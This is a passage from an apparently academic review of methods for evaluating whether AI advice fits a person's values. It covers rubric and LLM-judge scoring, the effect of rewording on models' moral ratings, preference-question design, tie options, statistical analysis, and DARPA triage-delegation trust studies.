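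Rubrics have their own biases. Longer reasoning tends to meet more criteria, so *MoReBench* added a second, length-corrected score. The wording of the criteria matters even more. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, two language models reviewed 11,450 of the criteria and rewrote the 44% that seemed to break *MoReBench*'s own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although their answers hadn't changed. Looser criteria will raise any model's score, so the higher figure isn't necessarily the true one, but a score of 71 means little by itself. Comparisons between models are safer, since the best and worst models were the same under both versions.

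An alternative is to measure how closely an answer resembles an expert's. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, scored answers to research-ethics cases by how similar they were in wording and meaning to an expert's written opinion. People without training did much worse than the models on wording but about as well on meaning. The method seems a poor choice for dilemmas because a sound answer loses points whenever the expert took another view.

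Neither approach settles which option is right. An ordinary rubric doesn't measure fit either, but an evaluator could write one that does. For 150 *MoReBench* scenarios, experts wrote criteria for reasoning within a single moral theory, such as Kant's or Bentham's. The same method could work for a value profile, with criteria for good advice to, for example, someone who puts loyalty well above rules. Experts could then judge reason alignment, provided they kept their own priorities out of the criteria.

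### Language models as judges

One reason to use models as judges is their low cost. *MoReBench* tested several models on whether answers met given criteria, using 7,176 pairs of answer and criterion that experts had already graded. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b graded the pairs for $1.91. Its F1, a measure that penalises both false positives and misses, was at least 76% in every group of cases. GPT-5 reached 77% and cost $156. A model can also apply the same instructions to thousands of answers without fatigue, although when comparing two answers it may change its choice if their order changes.

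A model can check criteria more easily than it can judge as people would, because the evidence for the criteria is in the text. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models match human judgements in carefully chosen scenarios. A model that matches human judgements in those scenarios may not match them in slightly different ones.

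Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 scenarios from an earlier study, led by Danica Dillion, in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings had correlated at .95 with people's. They then changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter, to change its meaning. For example, cutting off a village elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". In the United States, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded set from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, including Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

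The models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 to .99 on the original scenarios, but at .46 to .64 on the reworded ones. Rewording changed people's ratings by 2.2 points on average, and the models' by only 0.4 to 1.3. In the beard scenario, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. GPT-4o-mini also gave almost identical ratings to campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and campaigns to release rightfully convicted ones.

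Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, replied that many of the reworded scenarios made little sense. In one, someone rescued a tree from an injured kitten. People did find the rewordings more confusing than the originals, and disagreed more about them. Dillion and colleagues wrote 72 rewordings of their own, which also changed the meaning but stayed clear, and collected ratings from 727 people. On these scenarios, the models' correlations with people were .89 to .95. Two of the four models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, had done badly in the earlier test, so newer technology can't explain the difference, and the choice of scenarios must account for much of it.

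The reply doesn't fully resolve the problem, though. A campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners shouldn't confuse anyone, but GPT-4o-mini still misread it. Dillion and colleagues also reanalysed the disputed scenarios, where rewording had increased the models' average error by 1.08 points. After they allowed for confusion, an increase of 0.63 points remained. It stopped being statistically significant only when they also allowed for how much people disagreed, and even then the estimate was 0.44, from just 30 pairs of scenarios. This last adjustment removes too much for ethical dilemmas. People disagree about dilemmas by definition, so a judge that does worse where people disagree will do worse on dilemmas.

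The effect of small changes matters because treatment and control answers can be nearly identical. "Speak to Martin before you report him" and "Speak to Martin after you report him" differ by one word, and Ruth would care a great deal about the difference. Changes to the dilemma itself also cause problems. In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) varied the consequences, emotions and relationships in moral dilemmas for 22 models. Nearly all of the models shifted their judgements, but the changes that affected them most were not the ones that affected people most.

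### Correlation and the individual

Ratings can correlate strongly and still differ widely, because correlation measures whether they rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two older OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated strongly with people's but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated bad actions worse than people did and good actions better. One model used only nine different scores for all 60 situations, while the human averages took 57 different values. Used as a judge, such a model would often give two decent answers the same score when people could tell them apart.

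In Dillion and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's ratings were on average about as high as people's, but an average like that can hide errors in opposite directions, which cancel out. Its typical error was about one point on the nine-point scale. Two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.23 points on average. (The two figures are calculated a little differently, but not enough to close the gap.)

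Later models aren't reliably better at matching people. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested models on dilemmas about driverless cars. A GPT-4 version from January 2024 came closest to human judgements, and most of the GPT-4o and o1 models that followed were further away. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large study which found that training a model to be a useful assistant also makes it worse at imitating people, and that this effect grows with each generation. More capable models may well follow a rubric better, but that doesn't make them better stand-ins for Ruth.

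All of these comparisons use averages over many people, but an alignment rating concerns one person. Dillion and colleagues also gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the age, sex, country, education, employment, religion and type of residence of 16,000 survey respondents, and had it predict each person's answers to 36 questions about family values. Its predictions correlated with the real answers at .28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. Sorensen and colleagues' results suggest that a value profile should work better than demographic facts. But a model whose ratings correlate with the public's average at .95 may still predict Ruth's views poorly.

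The errors may also be worse for some people than others. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimated those of people elsewhere.

### Consistent but wrong

Consistency helps an evaluator compare many versions of an AI, because she can see small differences that the variation in human ratings would hide. But it doesn't make the ratings accurate. When GPT-4o-mini rated the harmless shave ten times, its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.17, but their average was more than four points below the human average.

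Adding more models may not help. On Schröder and colleagues' reworded scenarios, the four models' ratings correlated with each other at .71 to .92, well above their correlations with people. A panel of these models would have looked reliable because its members agreed, even though they shared the same mistake. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines several models' moral ratings into a consensus and adjusts the models that diverge from it. Its stated aim is "coherence over correctness", which is reasonable if one only wants a common reference point, but an evaluator who wants to know what people think needs people's ratings for comparison.

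She can't rely on the model to flag its own mistakes either. In Dillion and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's stated confidence had almost no relation to the size of its errors, and GPT-4o-mini was further off when it was more confident. GPT-5 was much better at predicting which scenarios people would find confusing, with a correlation of .81, so a model could screen the dilemmas for confusing ones before anyone rates the answers.

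Before using a model for the ratings, the evaluator should have people judge a sample of the same answers. If the model is rating on Ruth's behalf, those people should include Ruth and others whose profiles are in use, not just a general crowd. The sample should contain pairs that differ by only a few words and dilemmas that divide people, since a model can do well on an easy sample and fail on these. If its ratings match people's on these too, it can reasonably judge the rest.

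## Setting the question, the scale and the analysis

Before collecting any data, the evaluator should decide what to ask the assessors about the AI's answers, which replies to allow and how to turn the replies into a result. Otherwise she could try several versions and report the one that makes the AI look best.

### Wording the question

Ruth can choose for any reason when she is asked "Which answer do you prefer?" Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, examined the reasons people give. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people choose between AI answers and comment on their choices, and kept only conversations about values or controversial subjects. A language model sorted the comments by reason. Helpfulness came up in 55.7% of the comments, factual accuracy in 29.5%, and agreement with the person's values in only 11.4%.

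People mentioned values 5.7% of the time for the quarter of pairs whose answers expressed the most similar values, 15.5% for the next quarter and 10.4% for the most different quarter, so mentions did not rise steadily as the answers diverged. People don't always write down their real reasons, and many of these pairs also differed in quality, so values would probably matter more between answers of similar quality. Even so, a preference alone is weak evidence about values.

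"Which answer better fits your values?" is closer to what the evaluator wants to know, but people may understand it in different ways. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one assessor, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. "Your values" is at least as vague. Ruth could take it to mean what she cares about, what she would do, or what a good person would do. A more concrete question might be "Which answer gives more weight to what matters most to you in a decision like this, even if you would rather not follow its advice?" The evaluator can test this wording by asking a few people to explain the question in their own words.

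The wording of a question can change people's choices even when the options stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare pairs of routes in a driving game, where one route might earn more points while the other showed better decisions. Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the standard the researchers had chosen, though the effect was statistically significant only in some settings. Rating advice is similarly ambiguous, because Ruth could judge either how it would turn out or how well reasoned it is.

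An evaluator who wants to know about both preference and fit should ask about preference first, on its own screen. If Ruth had to judge fit first, she might feel obliged to prefer the answer she had just called more like her. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, listeners similarly submitted an overall choice, which they couldn't change afterwards, before they saw any detailed questions.

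### Choosing between answers or scoring each one

Ruth can be asked to pick one of the two answers, which is a forced choice, or to score each answer separately on a rating scale, for example from 1 to 7. Choosing is quicker and seems to produce more agreement. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) compared the two methods on computer-generated gestures, and people finished each page about six seconds sooner when they chose. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both ways, and they agreed more when choosing for at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and criterion.

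But side-by-side comparison can exaggerate small differences. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), judges give more weight to unimportant differences in tone or style when they compare two answers than when they score each alone. The judges in those tests were language models, but people may well do the same.

The two methods can favour different answers. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research going back to 1971 in which people choose A over B but give B the higher score. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored AI answers from 1 to 7, singly and in pairs, and the two sets of scores implied different preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of these differences probably arose because the answers tied in one set but not in the other. In the gesture study, results from choices and ratings had a rank correlation of only about 0.45. So an evaluator shouldn't infer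 preferences from separate satisfaction scores, or treat a win by one method as equivalent to a win by the other.

A graded choice is a sensible compromise. Annotators for *Command A* (2025), a report on the language model of that name, could say that either answer was "much better" or "slightly better", or call a tie. Counting the strength of preference didn't change the ranking of models, but the researchers found that the finer scale made annotators more confident in their replies. A graded choice would also show whether Ruth's preference is strong or slight. She can give her satisfaction scores afterwards.

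### Five points or two

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) tested how much detail a rating scale needs. The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity, using a five-point scale. They kept the original toxicity ratings and made two simpler versions, one with three points and one binary with the neutral ratings removed. They trained seven language models on each of the three versions and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' output.

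Toxicity scores fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two, which makes the five-point version about 22% more effective than the binary one. The researchers also compared ways of handling disagreement between raters:

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority view | 0.158 |
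| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating was about 53% more effective than taking a majority vote. Raters disagreed on roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring full agreement discarded most of the data.

The study measured the toxicity of trained models, as scored by another model, which doesn't show whether five-point ratings are more accurate or closer to people's values. Participants also never used a binary scale. The researchers converted their five-point replies to binary ones, so the results show the harm from discarding detail, not how people behave when they have fewer options. Nearly everyone wants less toxicity, but people don't agree in the same way on which answer to a dilemma is better.

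It is better to collect detailed replies and keep each person's separate, because an evaluator can merge them later but can't split them again. This matters especially for alignment ratings, where a majority vote on which answer fits a person's values could overrule that person's own judgment.

### Letting people decline to choose

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependants. One group of 60 had to pick a patient in each of 15 cases. A second group of 62 could also reply "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 answers (about 30%).

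| | More popular patient | Other patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that had to choose | 83% | 17% | not offered |
| Group that could flip a coin | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| Same group, coin flips dropped | 89% | 11% | – |
| Same group, coin flips split equally | 77% | 23% | – |

Neither of the usual ways of handling ties reproduces the forced-choice result. Dropping the coin flips overstates support for the popular patient, and splitting them equally understates it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the people who chose the coin flip would have picked the popular patient when forced to choose. So they often had a leaning they didn't want to act on.

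McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are alike except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When people had to choose between them, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin instead, most did. Anyone who saw only the forced choices would think people felt strongly about one drink a week. An AI evaluation could mislead in the same way. If nearly every assessor leans slightly towards the treatment answer, that answer could win 90% of forced choices even though hardly anyone cares which one they get.

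People also decline for different reasons. They may find the options nearly equal, find both attractive or both unacceptable, or see that each is better in some respect. In a second survey, the researchers fitted a formula for each explanation to the replies of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. Near-equality fitted best for 29 of them and two attractive options for 22. No explanation fitted most of them.

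Language models decline to choose much less often than people do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026, at the FAccT conference on fairness in computing) gave models 14 kidney cases from the same research. The models rarely chose the coin flip when it was offered. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still far less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference. When the models had to choose a patient, they picked the less popular one in 0.2% to 6% of their answers, compared with 17% for people.

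The researchers then trained four models on 3,960 human decisions. The models declined to choose more often after training, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. In a university news article also called *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggests that people may decline because they don't want to accept agency. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. But an evaluator who uses a model to compare answers should check whether it ever rates two as equal, because a model that always picks a winner will make similar answers look further apart than people find them.

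A forced choice can also hide a preference for something neither option offers. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two options to each of 307 two-way dilemmas. One was a compromise and the other reframed the problem, for example by considering someone the original options ignored. People picked one of the added options about 60% of the time. Random picking would give 50%, so the preference for them was moderate, and most of it came from the compromises.

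This matters for Ruth because speaking to Martin first is a compromise between reporting him and saying nothing. If people prefer that answer to "report him", it may be because they like compromises and not because it suits Ruth. A sham-profile control helps separate these explanations, but only if the stranger's profile also produces a compromise in some dilemmas.

It therefore seems best to let assessors decline to choose, with a separate option for each reason. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) offers "Tie" and "Both Fail". *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) combines "both bad" with "cannot judge". That may suit factual questions, but in a dilemma it would hide the difference between rejecting both answers and being unable to judge them. In tests of language models, *Mind the Gap* (2026) separates "Equal" from "Depends" and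 reports both how often models stay neutral and which choices they make.

Some people will decline to choose just to save effort. But without that option, people who have no opinion tend to produce one anyway, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. Asking those who decline "If you had to pick one, which would it be?" deals with much of this. The evaluator then has a choice from everyone and knows how many people were reluctant to choose.

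### Presenting the two answers

If the treatment answer always appears on the left, any habit of picking the left-hand answer will look like a preference for the treatment. The evaluator should randomise the sides separately for each pair, preferably balancing them so that each assessor sees the treatment on the left in five pairs out of ten. She should also shuffle the dilemmas for each assessor. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that earlier studies found that people's moral judgements shift with the order of the scenarios.

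Assessors shouldn't know which answer the AI adapted to the profile, since knowing can change their ratings. Neutral labels such as A and B aren't enough if one answer begins "Because loyalty matters so much to you". The evaluator can tell the AI to use the profile without mentioning it, then ask a few outsiders who haven't seen the profile to guess which answer was adapted. If they are usually right, the text still reveals which one it is. Ruth can't do this check herself, since she may guess correctly just because the answer suits her.

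The answers should also match in length, layout and tone. In *Learning When to Trust*, annotators could consider length and politeness only when the answers were otherwise tied, but people can't always tell what has influenced them. It is safer to set the same word limit for both answers, have one AI rewrite them in the same style, and then check that the recommendations and reasons are unchanged. Perfect matching may be impossible, because advice based on loyalty may naturally sound warmer than advice based on rules, and removing all the warmth could remove part of what Ruth values.

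Attention checks catch people who click without reading. In their second kidney survey, McElfresh and colleagues excluded 18 of the 150 people in the coin-flip group for failing such checks. A check needs a correct reply that doesn't depend on anyone's values. For example, it can test whether people notice that one of the answers is about a different dilemma. Excluding people for making a strange moral choice would remove the unusual values that an adapted AI should be able to serve.

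Finally, Ruth should record what she would do before she reads any AI answer, because the answers could change her mind. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of how AI affects moral decisions, had a control group respond to 18 dilemmas without outside influence and used their decisions as the reference point. With Ruth's decision on record, the evaluator can calculate decision alignment and check whether she simply prefers whichever answer agrees with her. However, once Ruth has committed herself, she may favour an answer that defends her choice. Collecting her decision several days earlier should reduce that risk. The evaluator could also ask only a random half of the assessors for their decisions in advance and compare their preferences with the others'.

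### From choices to a percentage

The simplest result is the share of choices that favour the treatment answer. Suppose 20 assessors each make 10 forced choices, and 124 of the 200 favour the treatment. The share is 62%. If all the choices were independent, its standard error would be:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) = 0.034

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 69%, comfortably above an even split.

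But Ruth's ten choices aren't independent. If she likes gentle advice, she may favour the treatment in dilemma after dilemma, so her tenth choice adds less information than a new person's first. Suppose choices by the same assessor have a correlation of 0.2. With m choices per person and a correlation of ρ, the design effect shows how much the repetition inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

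Dividing 200 by 2.8 gives an effective sample of about 71 choices, which widens the interval to about 51% to 73%. This is still slightly too narrow, because with only 20 assessors a stricter calculation uses 2.09 standard errors instead of 1.96. That lowers the bottom of the interval to 50%, so the 62% is now a borderline result rather than clear evidence.

Adding assessors would help much more than collecting extra choices from the same people. If the 20 assessors made 20 choices each, the total would double to 400, but the effective sample would rise only from 71 to 83. Forty assessors making five choices each would keep the total at 200 and give an effective sample of 111.

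Lee provides a rule for planning the size of a study. An evaluator needs about 2.63/δ² independent choices, where δ is the true share's distance from 50%, to have a 90% chance of detecting a real preference at the 5% significance level. For a true share of 62%, δ is 0.12 and the evaluator needs about 183 choices. Multiplying by the design effect of 2.8 raises this to about 511, or 51 assessors making ten choices each. A study with 20 assessors could therefore easily miss a preference of this size, and finding no preference wouldn't show that the answers were equally good.

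If assessors can call a tie, the evaluator has to decide how to count it. Suppose assessors prefer the treatment in 94 comparisons and the control in 46, and call 60 ties. Dropping the ties gives the treatment 67%, while counting each as half a win, as *Command A* does, gives 62%. The kidney results show that neither figure can replace a forced choice, so the evaluator should report all three counts.

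### Comparing several versions

With more than two versions of the AI, a separate percentage for every pair soon becomes hard to read. The Bradley–Terry model gives each version a single strength, s, and puts it in place of utility in the choice formula used for reward models:

P(A over B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

A computer fits the strengths to the observed choices, as it did with Ruth's value weights. Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the evaluator can set the default AI's strength to zero. If the treatment beats the default in 62% of choices, the treatment's strength is 0.49. If the default beats a reversed-profile version in 70%, that version's strength is −0.85. The model predicts the treatment will beat the reversed-profile version about 79% of the time.

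When a direct comparison gives a very different figure from the model's, a single scale of strength doesn't describe people's choices well. This could happen if assessors judge different pairs by different standards, such as warmth in one pair and practicality in another. With only two versions, the model adds no information beyond the simple percentage.

Researchers often use the bootstrap to put intervals around the strengths, which means drawing many random samples from the data and refitting the model to each. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* uses 500 samples. If each assessor makes several choices, the evaluator should sample assessors, keeping all of each one's choices, rather than sample single choices. Otherwise she will repeat the mistake of treating Ruth's ten choices as if they came from ten different people.

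### Allowing for differences between people and dilemmas

Mixed-effects logistic regression handles repeated choices more directly. It predicts the log-odds that an assessor picks the treatment answer, meaning the logarithm of the chance that she does divided by the chance that she doesn't:

log-odds = overall preference + side effect + length effect + assessor's leaning + dilemma's leaning

The evaluator wants to know the overall preference. The side and length effects are adjustments that apply to everyone, estimating how much the treatment gains from appearing on the left or being longer. The leanings make the model "mixed". Ruth may favour treatment answers more than most people do, and those answers may be preferred more often on one dilemma than on another. The model treats these leanings as random draws around zero and estimates how widely they vary. Ali and colleagues used a version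 of this method for their five-point ratings, with separate leanings for each participant and each context.

An overall preference of 0.49 means that a typical assessor has a 62% chance of choosing the treatment on a typical dilemma when side and length give neither answer an advantage. If appearing on the left adds 0.1 to the log-odds and appearing on the right subtracts 0.1, the chance is 64% when the treatment is on the left and 60% when it is on the right.

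The dilemma leanings matter when everyone judges the same ten dilemmas. The design effect above is then too small, because it allows only for repeated assessors. For example, a treatment might win easily in three workplace dilemmas and do no better than the control in the other seven. With more assessors, the evaluator could measure that pattern more precisely, but she would need more dilemmas to estimate how the AI would do on new ones.

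## What assessors choose when a value-matched answer meets a baseline

Few experiments have measured people's values or decisions, shown each person both matched and unmatched AI decisions, and asked which they trust or would choose. Their results seem to conflict. Military medics usually preferred an AI that made triage decisions as they would, but people looking for advice on everyday dilemmas most often picked an AI that recommended the opposite of what their values favoured.

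### Medics and the In the Moment programme

DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, started the In the Moment programme to find out whether people will hand difficult decisions to an AI that shares their priorities. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust for this purpose as the willingness to delegate such decisions. The programme works on battlefield triage, where experienced medics disagree.

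*In the Moment*, DARPA's call for proposals, outlined an experiment in which triage professionals would read the decisions of an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and an experienced human, without knowing which was which. They would then choose the one they would delegate to. The baseline could be the aligned algorithm without its knowledge of the attributes. This is a good control because both versions have the same medical knowledge and answer the same multiple-choice questions. Length and tone probably influence these choices less than they influence ratings of written advice.

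In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and analysed data from 64. Each participant first answered triage questions that measured attributes such as merit focus and affiliation focus. The researchers then chose two target profiles for the AI, the most and the least similar to the participant's own. Each participant saw decisions from an aligned AI, a misaligned AI and the baseline, and rated how much they trusted each.

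In forced choices between the aligned AI and the baseline, people chose the aligned AI 85% of the time. Each extra unit of alignment was associated with 2.75 times the odds of delegating, enough to turn an even chance into 73%. Alignment scores correlated with trust at .22 when the researchers aligned the AI on a single attribute (189 ratings from 63 people) and at .23 when they aligned it on several at once (256 ratings from 64 people).

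DARPA had set preliminary targets for both measures. For delegation, it wanted a 60% preference over the baseline in the first phase and 85% in the second (80% elsewhere in the same document). The medics' choices met the higher figure. For trust, it wanted an intraclass correlation with the alignment score of 0.3 and then 0.5. Differences in level also lower an intraclass correlation, so it is normally no higher than an ordinary correlation, and .23 falls short of both targets. The programme therefore seems to have predicted which AI the medics would choose, but not to have produced a score that could serve as a proxy for their trust.

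The 85% is unlikely to be due to chance. If it covers 256 choices, four from each medic, and choices by the same medic correlate at 0.2, the design effect is 1.6 and the effective sample is 160. The 95% interval is then about 79% to 91%. A bigger uncertainty is who made the choices. McVay and colleagues attribute them to "delegators", and if that excludes medics who wouldn't delegate to any AI, the 85% applies only to medics willing to delegate to at least one.

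Other work from the programme is similar. *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to validate the idea. A later journal article states its main finding in its title, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025). Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the company's own aligned system earned higher trust ratings than baseline models in the first phase, though Kitware has an obvious interest in that result.

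### How a correlation of .23 can go with a majority of 85%

A correlation of .23 means that alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. This is compatible with such a large majority because ratings also reflect how trusting each medic is. Some medics trust almost any decision-maker and others trust almost none, which weakens a correlation calculated across everybody's ratings. But when one medic chooses between two AIs, her general level of trust applies to both and doesn't affect her choice.

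Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that on a five-point scale:

- a medic typically rates the aligned AI 0.44 points above the baseline
- medics' general levels of trust have a standard deviation of 0.9 points
- each single rating also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points

The correlation between alignment and trust is half the gap divided by the overall standard deviation of the ratings:

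0.22 / √(0.22² + 0.9² + 0.3²) = 0.23

When a medic chooses between the two answers, the 0.9 cancels out. The difference between one medic's two ratings has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2 = 0.42, so the gap of 0.44 is slightly more than one standard deviation above zero. If the differences follow a normal curve, the medic would favour the aligned AI 85% of the time.

Ties and slight preferences add to the gap, because a forced choice counts them as wins, as it did with the kidney patients. If the correlation of .23 is already adjusted for differences between medics, this effect would have to account for more of the gap.

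The 85% can help a developer decide whether to ship the aligned version or the baseline. The .23 is more useful to a commander who wants to know how much medics will trust the AI, because it implies that most of the variation in trust comes from something else.

### The effect of choosing extreme targets

McVay and colleagues picked the most and least similar profiles, which widened the range of alignment scores. A wider range raises a correlation even if each unit of alignment adds the same amount of trust. If the scores had been half as spread out, the same relationship would have produced a correlation of about .12. The correlation of .23 therefore depends on this mix of AIs and would probably be lower among AIs that medics might realistically choose between.

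The 85% figure compares the aligned AI with the baseline, so the misaligned AI doesn't affect it directly. But the aligned AI had the closest available profile, and McVay and colleagues found that the difference in alignment between it and the baseline was greater than the variation in people's own attribute scores. Participants were therefore choosing between decision-makers who differed more than two medics normally would. An experiment needs a noticeable contrast to find an effect, and this one shows that medics can recognise a clear match and want it. Whether they would notice a finer adjustment remains open.

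Another possible reason for the majority is that medics like consistency. An AI with a target profile has consistent priorities, while the baseline may look arbitrary. Asking medics to choose between the aligned and misaligned AIs would test this, because both have clear priorities. The trust ratings are some evidence against this explanation, since they include the misaligned AI and still rise with alignment.

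### Civilians and British medics

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study for the same programme with 263 civilians who had no medical training. The study was a joint project of the defence contractor SoarTech and the University of Massachusetts Lowell. Each participant made a triage decision, then read what a synthetic decision-maker had chosen in a parallel scenario. In one pair, both scenarios included a child whose quality of life would improve with treatment, but the injury, its cause and the child's sex differed. The alignment score was 1 if the participant and the decision-maker made the same choice and 0 if they made opposite ones.

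People trusted the decision-maker more when it had chosen as they had. The odds ratio was 1.87, so if half the ratings of a misaligned decision-maker reached a given level of trust, about 65% of the ratings of an aligned one would. The correlation was .22 among 45 people from Amazon's crowdworking site and .15 among 218 from Reddit, not far from the medics' results, so expertise doesn't seem necessary for the effect. But some of the correlation is built in, because the survey included statements about whether the decision-maker's approach matched the participant's own, as well as about trust. The pilot also had no baseline AI, so it didn't test whether adapting an AI improves on leaving it alone.

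Smith and colleagues also showed explanations automatically to one group, let a second group see them by pressing a button, and gave a third group none. They conclude that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI, but their estimates suggest the opposite. Compared with offering the button, removing explanations multiplied the odds of higher trust by 0.64 when the AI disagreed with the participant and by about 0.90 when it agreed. Neither the drop in trust nor the difference between the two cases was statistically significant, so the pilot doesn't establish how explanations and agreement interact.

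*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by Dstl in March 2026, describes a British trial held in October 2025 at Colchester and Brize Norton. Dstl, the UK government's defence research laboratory, borrowed DARPA's methods and measured medics' attributes, first on a desktop and then in virtual reality. The attributes included merit focus, affiliation focus and the weight they gave to patients' quality of life. The medics then reviewed decisions presented as a medic's but made by an AI that was either aligned or misaligned with them, and considered whether they would delegate to it. The article gives no figures.

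The British researchers didn't tell participants that the medic was an AI until afterwards, which kept attitudes to machines from affecting the comparison. But this means the answers measure whether participants would trust a like-minded colleague, and they might refuse to hand the same decisions to software.

### Matching the decision or matching the reasons

An AI may agree with Ruth about how to deal with her colleague but misunderstand her reasons. Decision alignment means that it recommends the option her values favour, and reason alignment means that it justifies its recommendation by the values she puts first. "Speak to Martin first, because loyal friends give each other a chance" has both. "Speak to Martin first, because careful staff check the facts before filing a report" has only decision alignment. "Report Martin now, because a loyal friend would stop him before he loses his job"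 has only reason alignment.

Park and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants completed the 21-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values, then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. In one dilemma, the person must choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for an important work presentation. The table below shows the three replies for someone who ranks benevolence above achievement. Its last column gives each advisor's share of choices across all participants and dilemmas.

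| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-match | Go to the party | Maya needs her friend there | 31% |
| Decision-only | Go to the party | Being reliable builds a strong reputation | 29% |
| Reasons-only | Stay home and prepare | Friendship shouldn't rest on a depleted performance | 40% |

Each advisor had a colour name, such as AdvisorBot Blue, and kept the same role throughout. After each dilemma, participants said which advisor they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. The reasons-only advisor beat the full-match advisor by 8.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 13.7) and the decision-only advisor by 10.1 points (3.9 to 16.2).

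Vote-splitting could explain this apparent preference for shared reasons over shared decisions. Two advisors recommended the option that the person's values favoured, and only one recommended the other option. Suppose participants ignored the reasons. In 60% of cases they wanted the option their questionnaire favoured and picked at random between the two advisors who recommended it, and in 40% they wanted the other option. The advisors' shares would be 30%, 30% and 40%, almost exactly the actual result.

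Comparing the full-match and decision-only advisors is a cleaner way to test whether reasons matter, because the two always made the same recommendation. Their shares were 31% and 29%, too close to tell apart. Reasons may matter more than this suggests, since the differences between them were not always obvious. When annotators compared replies that recommended the same thing for different reasons, they rated the difference at only 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5. But when they read single replies, they identified the intended value in 94% of cases and the recommendation in 98%.

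Park and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that people want reason alignment. It is stronger evidence that people often want to ask an advisor whose recommendation differs from the one implied by their own questionnaire answers. The two decision-aligned advisors got 60% of the choices, compared with the 67% they would have got if people had picked at random.

The dilemmas were also unusual. The researchers searched 200 everyday cases in *MoReBench* for ones that set opposing kinds of values against each other, such as benevolence against achievement. Two language models agreed on such an opposition in only 39 cases, and most of the rest set neighbouring values against each other. The final eight came from the 18 cases that passed further checks. Ruth's dilemma wouldn't have qualified, because benevolence and conformity are not opposites in Schwartz's system.

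### What the participants would have done

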